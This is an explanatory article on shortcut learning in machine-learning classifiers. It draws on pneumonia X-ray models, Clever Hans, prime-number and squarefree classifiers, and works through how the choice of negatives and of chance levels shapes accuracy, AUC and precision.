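# Shortcut learning: when a classifier solves an easier related test instead of its target task

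## What it means to solve an easier test instead of the task

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained classifier to use a simpler rule that gives the right answer on most of the available examples. Such a classifier can score well on a task without having learned it. Researchers also use the terms "spurious correlations" and "Clever Hans behaviour", and they have found cases in many fields. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, mentions one from sheet-metal manufacturing, where models that should have predicted product quality from the applied forces relied on production speed instead.

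In a well-known case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans. The images also differed in small ways, such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was correct on more than 99.9% of the scans from each system. The pneumonia network could therefore achieve much of its performance by recognising the hospital and applying that hospital's pneumonia rate. It scored very well on new scans from the same two systems and clearly worse on scans from a third, in Indiana.

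The target task here is to decide whether a scan shows pneumonia. Scans that show it are positive examples, and the rest are negative examples. An easier test is a simpler criterion that agrees with the target task on many examples, such as whether the scan comes from Mount Sinai. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it in place of the target task. A model may ignore an easier test that is present in the data, so finding one does not show that the model relies on it. The hospital is also a confounder, a property that goes together with the right answer in the data without being the right answer.

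### Scoring a classifier

A rule could ignore the lungs and answer "pneumonia" for every scan from Mount Sinai and "no pneumonia" for every scan from NIH. The joint test set of Zech and colleagues held 8,388 scans from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At each hospital's overall pneumonia rate, about 2,870 of the Mount Sinai scans and 265 of the NIH scans would be positive, so the base rate (the share of all scans with pneumonia) is about 10%. The table shows how the hospital rule scores on this set, next to a rule that always answers "no pneumonia".

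| Metric | Definition | Hospital rule | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all answers that are right | 24,667 of 30,450 = 81% | 90% |
| Recall | share of positives accepted | 2,870 of 3,135 = 92% | 0% |
| Specificity | share of negatives rejected | 21,797 of 27,315 = 80% | 100% |
| Precision | share of accepted examples that are positive | 2,870 of 8,388 = 34% | undefined |
| AUC | probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, ties counting half | 0.86 | 0.5 |

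Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive ranks above a random negative, with ties counting as half. A random positive comes from Mount Sinai with probability 0.92 and a random negative comes from NIH with probability 0.80, so ranking Mount Sinai scans above NIH scans puts the positive first in about 73% of pairs. In another 25%, both scans come from the same hospital and tie, which brings the AUC to roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues ranked the actual test scans by hospital alone and obtained 0.861.

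Chance level is the score of a method that ignores the input, and it depends on the metric. For AUC it is always 0.5. For accuracy it depends on the base rate. On this test set, a rule that labels everyone negative reaches 90% accuracy and beats the hospital rule. Precision also depends on the base rate. With its threshold set to catch 95% of cases, the network trained on data from both hospitals had a precision of 49% at Mount Sinai and 1.5% at NIH, largely because NIH had so few cases.

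That network's AUC was 0.931 on the joint test set, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. Scans from a single hospital can't be ranked by which hospital they came from, so the lower figures better reflect what the network had learned about lungs. Both are well above 0.5, the score for random guessing, so the common claim that the network learned next to nothing about pneumonia is too strong. Even the lower figures may overstate what it learned, because a network can also use differences between departments within a hospital. Another network distinguished scans from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department without a single error, and the two had different pneumonia rates (41.1% and 32.8% among portable scans).

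The best evidence that these networks relied on the hospital comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues set the prevalence at each hospital. They drew training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept overall prevalence at 5%. When prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new scans from those hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on Indiana. Indiana had only 39 positive scans, so its scores are uncertain, but the gap in the unbalanced cohort is far larger than that uncertainty.

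### Rules that pass the same test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by which tests they pass. Its example task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training pictures. For example, "answer star if there is a white pixel" fails because both shapes contain white pixels. Some rules work on the training pictures but fail on new pictures from the same source. A smaller group works on both, and it includes shortcuts as well as the rule that people intended. Unlike shortcuts, the intended rule keeps working when conditions change in ways that should not matter.

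In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple fully connected network learned to use location, so it easily classified new pictures from the same source but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

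A held-out test, which uses examples kept back from training, could not have revealed this. Suppose the easier test and the right answer disagree on a share ε of the examples that a source produces. A classifier that relies only on the easier test then has an expected accuracy of 1 − ε on any random sample from that source. In the toy problem, ε is zero for location and shape, so both rules score 100% on every sample. If ε is 0.1, an accuracy of 90% is equally consistent with a classifier that relies only on the easier test and one that attempts the target task but gets a tenth of the answers wrong. More test data from the same source would make the accuracy estimate more precise but would not distinguish between these two explanations.

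The held-out test can even favour the shortcut. On the joint X-ray data, a network that uses the hospital as well as the lungs will outscore one that uses the lungs alone. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. They distinguish it from underspecification, where many rules score equally well and the training procedure returns an arbitrary one. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models performed similarly on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour.

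However, failure under changed conditions does not by itself prove that a classifier used a shortcut. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, compared eight ways of turning brain scans into numerical features, across 17 public datasets. With all eight, a simple classifier could recognise the type of MRI sequence within a dataset, but with most of them it failed on a dataset left out of training. It failed because the same content lay along different directions in the feature space for different datasets. The features also recorded which dataset a scan came from, but none of the four methods used to remove that signal improved transfer.

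People decide which rule a classifier is meant to learn. In a popular test problem, classifiers sort pictures into waterbirds and landbirds. The background is a shortcut if the task is to identify the type of bird, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that it would be the relevant feature if the task were to identify the habitat.

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. One recent proposal, in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, and during deployment it carries none. The hospital example fits this definition well, but location in the toy problem does not.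 Shape already determines the answer there, so location adds no information, yet the network still relied on it. In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023) focus on difficulty instead. They count a spurious feature as a potential shortcut for a given model only if that model can predict it more easily than the true answer, so a shortcut for one model need not be a shortcut for another. The toy problem is consistent with this, since a convolutional network, whose design makes position hard to use, would not have learned the location rule.

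Shortcut learning is distinct from two related problems, overfitting and label leakage. An overfitted classifier has learned peculiarities of its training examples and fails on new examples from the same source, whereas a shortcut still works on them. Label leakage occurs when the input contains evidence that someone has already settled the answer, such as the ink that surgeons draw around a suspicious mole or the chest tube that treats a collapsed lung. A classifier can use this evidence as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues note that cues from common medical practice may work at other hospitals but still be useless in an emergency room, where the patient has no tube yet.

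### Three ways an easier test can relate to its target

An easier test can check a condition that is necessary for the target but not sufficient. Every prime number above 5 is free of the factors 2, 3 and 5, so a classifier that checks only for those factors accepts all such primes and has 100% recall. Its only errors are composite numbers that pass the check, which between 7 and 100 are 49, 77 and 91. These are hard negatives, because rejecting them requires solving the target task. Composite numbers that the check rejects are easy negatives. If most negatives in the test set are hard, the classifier's specificity will be low, but its recall will still be 100%.

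The easier test may instead determine only part of the answer. The Möbius function, from number theory, is 0 for any number divisible by a square larger than 1. For all other numbers, it is +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. A classifier that can only detect square factors gets every zero right but has to guess the sign for the remaining numbers. Its only errors are wrong signs, which it gives for about half of those numbers.

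A mere correlate of the target, such as the hospital, has no logical connection to it, so using it produces both false positives and false negatives. On the X-ray test set, the hospital rule wrongly accepts about 5,500 Mount Sinai scans without pneumonia and misses all of the roughly 265 NIH scans with it, so the errors cluster by hospital. If the correlation changes, for instance at a new hospital, the correlate can stop helping or make predictions worse. Neither of the number-theoretic tests would fail this way as long as the arithmetic stayed the same.

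Such clustering occurs in pathology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) evaluates ten large models that turn tissue images into features for other classifiers to use. The medical centre could be predicted from these features more accurately than the tissue source or the cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives the accuracy for the centre as 93–99% for all but one of the ten models. When a classifier built on these features got the cancer type wrong, the cause was images of other cancer types from the same centre.

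The pattern of errors is stronger evidence here than the 93–99%, because a model's features can reveal the hospital without its predictions depending on it, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. Training can also weaken the dependence. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that additional training to reduce the effect of stain and scanner differences raised an index of robustness to the medical centre by between 0.048 and 0.366 for every model tested, with comparatively small changes in how well the features separated the classes.

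### Clever Hans

The case of a horse named Hans is a model for the controls that researchers now apply to classifiers. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans, who appeared to read, spell and calculate, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested the horse and reported his results in *Clever Hans* (1907).

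Pfungst first kept the answer from the questioner, so that the questioner could not give hints but the problem stayed the same. Hans read numbers off cards correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see it. For addition, two men each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the result. A bystander who knew the answer could still give it away. Hans named the weekday of a date correctly in 4 of 14 trials, and the horse's keeper, standing nearby, turned out to have known those four answers.

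Next Pfungst used blinders to change what the horse could see. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Earlier trials with smaller blinders were far less clear, because in 39 of the 108 it was uncertain whether Hans had peeked. He answered correctly in 72% of those 39. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that the horse didn't need visual signs.

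Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right count, which stopped it. To set the cue against the right answer, Pfungst asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap. Hans answered 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort ended the same way.

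## How the mix of negative examples gives an easier test a good score

An easier test's score depends on the examples in the test set as well as on the test itself. Three numbers determine it: the share of test-set examples that are positive (p), the share of positives that pass the easier test (t), and the share of negatives that fail it (s). If a classifier relies only on the easier test, t is its recall and s is its specificity.

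Such a classifier is right about the positives that pass and the negatives that fail, so

accuracy = pt + (1 − p)s.

It accepts the positives that pass, a share pt of all examples, and the negatives that pass, a share (1 − p)(1 − s). Therefore

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)(1 − s)).

For the AUC, take a random positive and a random negative. The positive ranks higher if it passes and the negative fails, which has probability ts. The two tie if both pass, with probability t(1 − s), or if both fail, with probability (1 − t)s. Counting ties as half gives

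AUC = ts + ½[t(1 − s) + (1 − t)s] = (t + s)/2.

The hospital rule for pneumonia has an AUC of 0.86 by this formula, with t = 0.92 and s = 0.80. The formula does not include the base rate p.

When the easier test checks a necessary condition, every positive passes and t = 1. The AUC is then (1 + s)/2 and the accuracy is p + (1 − p)s, so for a given base rate both depend only on s, the share of easy negatives. On the numbers from 7 to 100, the rule "not divisible by 2, 3 or 5" accepts all 22 primes and rejects 69 of the 72 composites, so s is 96%, the accuracy is 97% and the AUC is 0.98. If the test set held only the 22 primes and the three composites the rule accepts, s would be zero and the same rule would have an AUC of 0.5.

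For integers drawn at random, arithmetic determines s. In other settings, s often depends on a choice the researcher makes. For example, many datasets in biology and the study of graphs contain artificially generated negatives.

### Choosing a chance level

For accuracy, the usual chance level is the score of always guessing the larger class. If positives are the minority, always answering "no" is right for a share 1 − p of the examples. An easier test with t = 1 beats this only if p + (1 − p)s > 1 − p, which means

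s > (1 − 2p)/(1 − p).

When the classes are the same size, the easier test beats the larger-class guess if any of the negatives are easy. If a third of the examples are positive, s must exceed 50%, and if a tenth are positive, it must exceed 89%. When most examples are positive, the larger-class guess is "yes", and the easier test beats it whenever s is above zero.

This condition can be derived more simply, for any t. The rule differs from a constant "no" only on the examples it accepts, and it is right about those that are positive and wrong about the rest. It is therefore more accurate than the constant "no" exactly when its precision is above one half. Its AUC, by contrast, is above 0.5 whenever t + s > 1.

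So a classifier can be above chance by AUC and below it by accuracy. The hospital rule, for example, has an AUC well above 0.5, but its accuracy is 81%, compared with 90% for always answering "no". About a tenth of the scans are positive, so even answering "yes" for a random tenth of them would be right about 82% of the time (0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82). The AUC shows that the rule's answers carry information about the right ones, but acting on them produces more errors than never answering "yes". A claim that a score is "above chance" should therefore specify the metric and the constant or random guess used for comparison.

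### A published prime-number classifier

In *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a neural network (a ResNet combined with a transformer) to tell primes from composites. They trained it on the integers up to 1 million and tested it on those from 1 million to 3 million. It recognised more than 99% of the primes and 79% of the composites, and Lee and Kim took this as a sign of deep abstraction and generalisation.

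They did not compare the network with a check for small factors, but the comparison is easy to calculate. There are 216,816 primes up to 3 million, according to William Stein's *How Many Primes are There?* (2007), and 78,498 up to 1 million, according to the PrimePages article of the same name. That leaves 138,318 primes among the 2 million test numbers, or 6.9%. Of every 30 consecutive integers, 8 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so 533,334 of the test numbers pass the check, including all the primes and 395,016 composites. The second and third columns below come from this new calculation.

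| Metric | Network, as published | "Not divisible by 2, 3 or 5" | Always "composite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99.94% | 100% | 0% |
| Specificity | 79.04% | 78.78% | 100% |
| Precision | 27.04% | 25.93% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 80.55% | 80.25% | 93.08% |
| AUC | 0.895 | 0.894 | 0.5 |

The network scores almost the same as a rule made of three divisibility checks, and both are less accurate than always answering "composite". The network and the rule differ most in precision, by about one percentage point, and the base rate seems to account for this gap. The published recall, specificity and precision are consistent only if 7.21% of the tested numbers were prime, but primes make up 6.92% of the stated range. The reason for this difference is unclear. On a test set with 7.21% primes, the rule would have a specificity of 79.03%, a precision of 27.04% and an accuracy of 80.54%. The published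 figures also imply that the network classified 26.66% of the tested numbers as prime, which is close to the rule's rate of 8 in 30, or 26.67%.

Lee and Kim later tested the network on the integers from 4 million to 6 million and reported a precision of 0.24 and a specificity of 0.78. That range contains about 129,700 primes, so the rule would have a precision of 0.243 and a specificity of 0.784.

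#### What the encoding gives away

The input format makes these three checks unusually easy to learn. Lee and Kim represented each number as a single 1 in a cube of zeros, 150 cells long on each side. The three coordinates of the 1 are the number's digits in base 150. For example, 1,000,007 is 44 × 22,500 + 66 × 150 + 107, so its coordinates are 44, 66 and 107. The last coordinate is the remainder when the number is divided by 150. Since 150 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 5, this remainder shows whether the number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The remainder 107 is not divisible by any of them, so the rule wrongly accepts 1,000,007, which equals 29 × 34,483.

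To apply the rule, the network just has to learn which of 150 remainders can belong to a prime. Only 40 of them can, leaving aside the primes 2, 3 and 5. A random twentieth of the training numbers contains each remainder more than 300 times. This would explain why recall peaked before the network had seen 5% of the training data, which Lee and Kim describe as rapid convergence. Divisibility by 7 is harder to learn from this input because it involves all three coordinates. If the coordinates are a, b and c, the number is a multiple of 7 only when 2a + 3b + c is.

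Separate experiments confirm that accuracy depends heavily on the input format. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Integers Based on Residue Classes via Modern Deep Learning Algorithms*, trained networks to find a number's remainder on division by small primes. A simple network given the plain number told odd from even with only chance accuracy, about 50%, but it reached 100% when given the binary digits, the last of which is the answer. For remainders on division by 3, even BERT, a large pretrained language model, stayed at the chance level of about 33% when given decimal digits, while networks given base-three digits reached 100%.

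Changing the size of the cube would test this explanation directly. If the sides were 149, a prime number, the last coordinate would no longer show whether a number has any small factor. Sides of 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, would make it show divisibility by 7 as well as 2, 3 and 5, and specificity on the original test range should rise to about 83%. Lee and Kim used sides of 150 in their main experiments. That cube has only 3.4 million cells, so the test up to 6 million needed a larger encoding, but they do not give its dimensions.

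Lee and Kim did vary another setting, the class weight, which multiplies the penalty for errors on primes to compensate for their rarity, and the outcome fits the rule. Among the training numbers that pass the rule, there are about 2.4 composites for every prime. A network that detects only whether a number passes should reject all of these numbers when the weight is below 2.4 and accept all of them when it is higher. Raising the weight further should change nothing, because numbers that fail the rule are never prime. They found a prime recall of 0% at a weight of 3, a higher recall at 5, and no significant differences between 7 and 25, which they had not expected. The switch came a little later than this simple calculation predicts. A network with finer information about each number would have kept gaining recall and losing specificity as the weight rose.

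#### Whether the network uses a sieve

Lee and Kim argued from three experiments that their network had not learned the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes by crossing out the multiples of 2, then 3, then 5, and so on up to the square root of the largest number. In the first, they left the numbers below 10,000 out of training, so the network never saw the small primes. In the second, they trained only on numbers up to 100,000. Composites in that range have a prime factor of at most 316, whereas some in the test range have no prime factor below 1,700. In the third, they trained on the numbers from 2 million to 3 million and tested on smaller ones. Performance dropped slightly in the second experiment and hardly changed in the others.

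However, leaving out small numbers does not hide small factors. Of the 990,000 numbers from 10,000 to 1 million, about 726,000 are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and all of these are labeled "composite". The network can learn from them that certain remainders never belong to a prime, without seeing 2, 3 or 5 as examples. The second experiment is evidence against a complete sieve, and so is the specificity of 79%, since a complete sieve would reject every composite. We would expect all three results from a network that had learned only the first three steps of the sieve, because the same 150 remainders recur in the same order everywhere on the number line.

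This also explains why the network worked on far larger numbers. Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with ranges that started at 10⁸ and at 10¹², and the recall for primes and composites was similar. Near 10¹², where only about 3.6% of integers are prime, the rule would still have 100% recall and 76% specificity, but its precision would be only about 14%.

The breakdown of the errors fits the rule less well. Lee and Kim report that the network wrongly accepted 71% of the products of two primes, 30% of the numbers with three prime factors, 8% of those with four and 1.5% of those with five. The rule predicts a decline, because a number with more factors is more likely to have 2, 3 or 5 among them, but by a rough count it would accept only about 60% of the products of two primes. The published specificity and the breakdown also can't describe the same answers to the same numbers. The specificity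 implies about 390,000 false positives, close to the rule's 395,016, whereas the breakdown adds up to roughly 464,000.

The breakdown may come from another training run, in which the network had learned a looser criterion. We could tell whether the network applied exactly this rule only from its answers to individual numbers. Its overall scores were no better than the rule would get, so they are no evidence that it had learned anything more about primes.

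### Other attempts to learn the primes

Other researchers have concluded the opposite, that machine learning can't predict primes at all. In *Deep-Learning the Landscape*, Yang-Hui He (2017) trained a network on the first 5,000 primes to predict the n-th prime from n. It got 5 of them (0.1%) right. Predicting the exact prime is much harder than giving a yes-or-no answer, since a guess that is off by one counts as wrong, so this result is weak evidence of how well a network could classify numbers.

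Kolpakov and Rocke (2024), in *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution*, nevertheless compared it with results from a classifier. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on the binary digits of all numbers up to 24 bits long. They reported a "true positive rate" of 2.2%, down from 3.0% for 18-bit numbers, and concluded that the model did no better than guessing. But those percentages are shares of all numbers, and only 6.4% of the 24-bit numbers are prime. "True positive rate" normally means the share of primes that the model accepts, which was 34% at 18 bits and 35% at 24 bits. The reported rate fell because primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Kakkar (2026), in *Neural Prime Sieves*, repeats the 2.2% figure as evidence of a fundamental limit.

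The conclusion that this model was close to guessing still holds, because it also accepted 32% of the composites, and its recall and specificity average 0.51. But a rule that accepts every odd number, which only requires reading the last binary digit, would have had a recall of almost exactly 100%, a specificity of 53% and an AUC of 0.77. The model did worse than this rule, so its failure doesn't show that primes are unlearnable. Kolpakov and Rocke also argue from theory that the sequence of primes is close to random, but they acknowledge that a program can list the primes up to any limit.

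Kakkar gave a network a different task, predicting which special families a known prime belongs to. A twin prime has another prime two above or two below it, and an isolated prime has neither. Recall for isolated primes rose from 0.81 near 5 × 10⁸ to 0.98 near 10¹⁶, far beyond the training range. Kakkar argues that the network must have become better at separating the two families, because recall does not depend on how common each one is. However, recall for twin primes fell from 0.94 to 0.53 over the same range. Every prime is either twin or isolated, so if the network always gives a prime exactly one of those labels, recall for one family is specificity for the other. The average of the two recalls fell from 0.88 to 0.76. The network mostly became more likely to answer "isolated" for both kinds of prime, and always answering "isolated" would give 100% recall for isolated primes. The input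 also includes the distance to the previous prime, which directly identifies the upper member of each twin pair. These upper members make up about half of all twin primes, close to the share that the network still found near 10¹⁶.

Accuracy can mislead in the same way. An Ulam spiral is a picture of the integers written in a spiral on a grid, with the primes marked in white. In *Machine Learnability as a Measure of Order in Aperiodic Sequences*, Dodgson, Joedhitya and colleagues (2025) hid 70% of the pixels in pieces of such spirals and trained networks to reconstruct the whole. The researchers point out that the networks' accuracy, 85–91%, was below the 94–96% of an all-black picture. They therefore added a second chance level, random guessing with the right share of primes, which has a precision of about 5% near 500 million and 6% below 25 million. The networks reached 19% and 24% when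 the training and test numbers came from the same region, so they had learned something. A network that accepted all the numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, or a random selection of them, would have a precision of 20% and 23%. This does not prove that the networks used those factors, because many other mixtures of rules would give a similar precision.

Dodgson and colleagues also report that networks trained near 500 million had the highest accuracy, even on smaller numbers, and infer that larger primes have a more learnable order. However, the published labels for the training and test regions appear to be swapped. The accuracy formula gives the share of primes in a test set from the accuracy, recall and specificity. That share is 5.2% for the result listed as training near 500 million and testing below 25 million, and 6.3% for the reverse. Primes are rarer among larger numbers, so the 5.2%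 must belong to a test near 500 million and the 6.3% to a test below 25 million. If the labels are swapped, the higher accuracy came from testing on larger numbers, where primes are rarer and a mostly black picture is more often right.

In principle, a network can learn primality from examples. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) proves this for the network with the shortest description among those that reproduce every training label. For random numbers up to N, the number of examples needed for an error rate of N^(−ν), with ν between 0 and 1, grows like N^ν times a logarithmic term. The shortest such network can't use the three-factor rule if the training data include a composite such as 49, which the rule mislabels as prime. But ordinary training doesn't search for the shortest network that fits every label. And if every composite in the data had a factor of 2, 3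 or 5, the rule would fit all the labels, so even the shortest network might use it.

### Checking more factors, and removing the easy composites

Each further prime checked raises s by less than the last. The check for 2 removes half of all numbers, the check for 7 removes a seventh of those that remain, and the check for 53 removes one in 53 of those that remain by then. For the integers from 1 million to 3 million, the approximate scores are as follows, with recall at 100% throughout.

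| Primes checked | Specificity (s) | Precision | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.7% | 14% | 56.9% | 0.77 |
| 2 and 3 | 71.6% | 21% | 73.6% | 0.86 |
| up to 5 | 78.8% | 26% | 80.2% | 0.89 |
| up to 7 | 82.9% | 30% | 84.1% | 0.91 |
| up to 13 | 86.8% | 36% | 87.7% | 0.93 |
| up to 31 | 91.0% | 45% | 91.6% | 0.96 |
| up to 53 | 92.8% | 51% | 93.3% | 0.96 |

Primes make up 6.9% of the numbers, so the rule is more accurate than always answering "composite" only if s, the share of composites it rejects, exceeds 92.6%. To reach that, it has to check divisibility by every prime up to about 50. Its AUC is then 0.96, but it still accepts nearly as many composites as primes. To reject every composite in this range, it would have to check every prime up to 1,723.

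Few small composites are hard to tell from primes, so a preference for primes among small numbers can be impossible to identify. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured how likely language models are to give each integer when asked for a random one. Models with instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests, seemed to favour primes. The comparison excluded even numbers and multiples of 5, leaving 16 composites up to 100. Thirteen of these are multiples of 3, and the other three are 49, 77 and 91. Avoiding multiples of 3 would produce almost the same result as preferring primes, so Ansari left the question open and suggested using a range up to 1,000.

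The choice of composites also mattered in a 2023 dispute about GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) first tested the model on 500 numbers, all prime. The share it labelled correctly fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Because the test had no negatives, always answering "prime" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composites and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". They concluded that the model's usual answer had changed but not its ability.

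Chen and colleagues then revised their test to use 500 primes and 500 random composites between 1,000 and 20,000. The March version scored 84.0% and the June version 51.1%. On this mix, s for the three-factor rule is about 82%, so the rule would score about 91%, higher than either version did.

The March version did much better on these random composites than on the ones that Narayanan and Kapoor chose. If it still recognised about 98% of the primes, its 84% accuracy means it rejected about 70% of the random composites. A test that checked only the last digit, which reveals the factors 2 and 5, would reject 67%. In the examples that Chen and colleagues print, the model rejected 16,450 as even and 9,175 as a multiple of 5, but missed the factor 3 in 4,323. A model that caught only obvious factors would produce this pattern, but confirming that explanation would require a breakdown of the model's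 answers by smallest factor.

Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately removed such clues. Each of their composites was a product of two primes above 30, so every one was a hard negative for the three-factor rule. The rule would accept all 500 primes and all 500 of these composites. Its recall would still be 100%, but its specificity would be zero, its accuracy and precision 50%, and its AUC 0.5. Extending the rule to every prime up to 29 would not change these scores.

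## A case worked out in full: predicting whether a number has a square factor

A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 30 is squarefree, but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. In *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to tell whether a number is squarefree. The transformers scored well above chance, and he traced the score to an easier test whose accuracy follows from arithmetic. He also trained them to predict the Möbius function, which is 0 if a number has a square factor. Otherwise, it is +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd.

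A quarter of all numbers are multiples of 4, a ninth are multiples of 9, and so on for the square of every prime. The share that avoids all these squares is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/25)(1 − 1/49)… = 6/π² ≈ 60.79%.

Always answering "squarefree" is therefore right 60.79% of the time. The Möbius function is +1 for about 30.40% of numbers, −1 for about another 30.40%, and 0 for the other 39.21%, so the best constant answer for it is 0.

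### Checking for small squares

Most numbers with a square factor have a small one. A rule that labels a number "squarefree" unless 4, 9 or 25 divides it therefore makes few errors. It labels every squarefree number correctly and errs only on numbers such as 49 and 98, whose square factors all come from primes above 5. The rule labels 3/4 × 8/9 × 24/25 = 64% of all numbers squarefree, and 60.79% actually are, so it is wrong for 3.21% of numbers and right for about 96.8% (Lowry-Duda gives 96.7%). Checking only for divisibility by 4 would already give 85.8% accuracy.

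A network that receives the number itself appears to learn this rule. Lowry-Duda (2026), in the talk *Using ML to guide and inspire rigorous computational number theory*, reports that such a network soon passes 90% on the squarefree question and 60% on the Möbius function. With more training, it approaches 100% and 70%. Paraphrasing the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, he describes the outcome as "nearly 100% accuracy and nearly 0% understanding". A rule that recognised every squarefree number and then guessed the sign would score 39.2% + 30.4% = 69.6% on the Möbius function, so the network need not have learned anything about the sign.

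### An input that hides the squares

To find out whether a model could learn anything else, Lowry-Duda chose an input that makes small squares hard to detect. He replaced each number with its remainders when divided by each of the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. For example, 25 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, 1 when divided by 3, 0 when divided by 5, and so on up to 25 when divided by 541.

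By the Chinese remainder theorem, these remainders identify every number below the product of the 100 primes, which is about 10²¹⁹. His numbers went up to only 10¹³, so the remainders for the first 13 primes would have been enough. The input therefore contained all the information needed for a perfect score. But no single remainder shows whether 4 divides a number. A remainder of 0 for the prime 2 shows that the number is even, but only half of all even numbers are multiples of 4. The remainders for odd primes help only if the model combines enough of them to reconstruct the number.

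The transformers had four layers and just over 10 million parameters. He drew 2 million numbers at random, trained on 1.8 million of them and kept the rest for evaluation. Within 200,000 training examples, the models reached 70.64% accuracy on the squarefree question and 50.98% on the Möbius function, which is 10 and 12 points better than always giving the most common answer. Training for much longer and changing the set-up did not improve the results.

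### What the model might have been computing

One possible explanation was that the models had learned to reconstruct the number, at least in part. Lowry-Duda tested this by training similar transformers on five related tasks.

| Input: remainders for | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the first 10 primes | the number itself | complete failure |
| the first 100 primes | whether the number is in the lower half of the range up to 10¹³ | no better than chance |
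| the first 100 primes | remainder on division by 4 | poor |
| the first 100 primes except 3 | remainder on division by 3 | no better than chance |
| the next 100 primes, 547 to 1,223 | whether the number is squarefree | no better than chance |

In the last four tasks, the models failed even though the input determines the right answer. He calls such models "one-sided oracles" because their success shows that the input contains useful information, but their failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

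Two of the failures surprised him. A model that could detect the factor 4 by reconstructing the number should have learned something about the remainder on division by 4. Reconstruction should also have worked with the second hundred primes, which identify a number just as well as the first hundred. He concluded that the original model wasn't reconstructing the number, and asked which primes it needed. A model that received only the remainders for 2 and 3 scored 70.1%, almost as high as the model with all 100.

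In the later talk, Lowry-Duda describes another check, which required no retraining. He shuffled the inputs of a trained model and measured its accuracy again. Any shuffle that left the remainders for 2, 3 and 5 in place had practically no effect.

### Why parity is enough

These results imply that a number's remainders after division by 2 and 3 are enough to predict whether it is squarefree with about 70% accuracy. We can check this without a network, and parity alone is enough to reach that accuracy.

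Doubling an odd squarefree number gives an even squarefree number, and every even squarefree number arises in this way. The even squarefree numbers up to some limit are therefore the doubles of the odd ones up to half that limit, so there are about half as many of them as there are odd ones. In other words, a squarefree number is twice as likely to be odd as even. (Lowry-Duda derives the same ratio from generating functions.) Since half of all numbers are even,

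P(squarefree, given even) = (1/3 × 6/π²) / (1/2) = 4/π² ≈ 40.53%

P(squarefree, given odd) = (2/3 × 6/π²) / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 81.06%.

The best guess for even numbers is "not squarefree", which is right 59.47% of the time. For odd numbers, the best guess is "squarefree", which is right 81.06% of the time. The average of the two accuracies is 70.26%.

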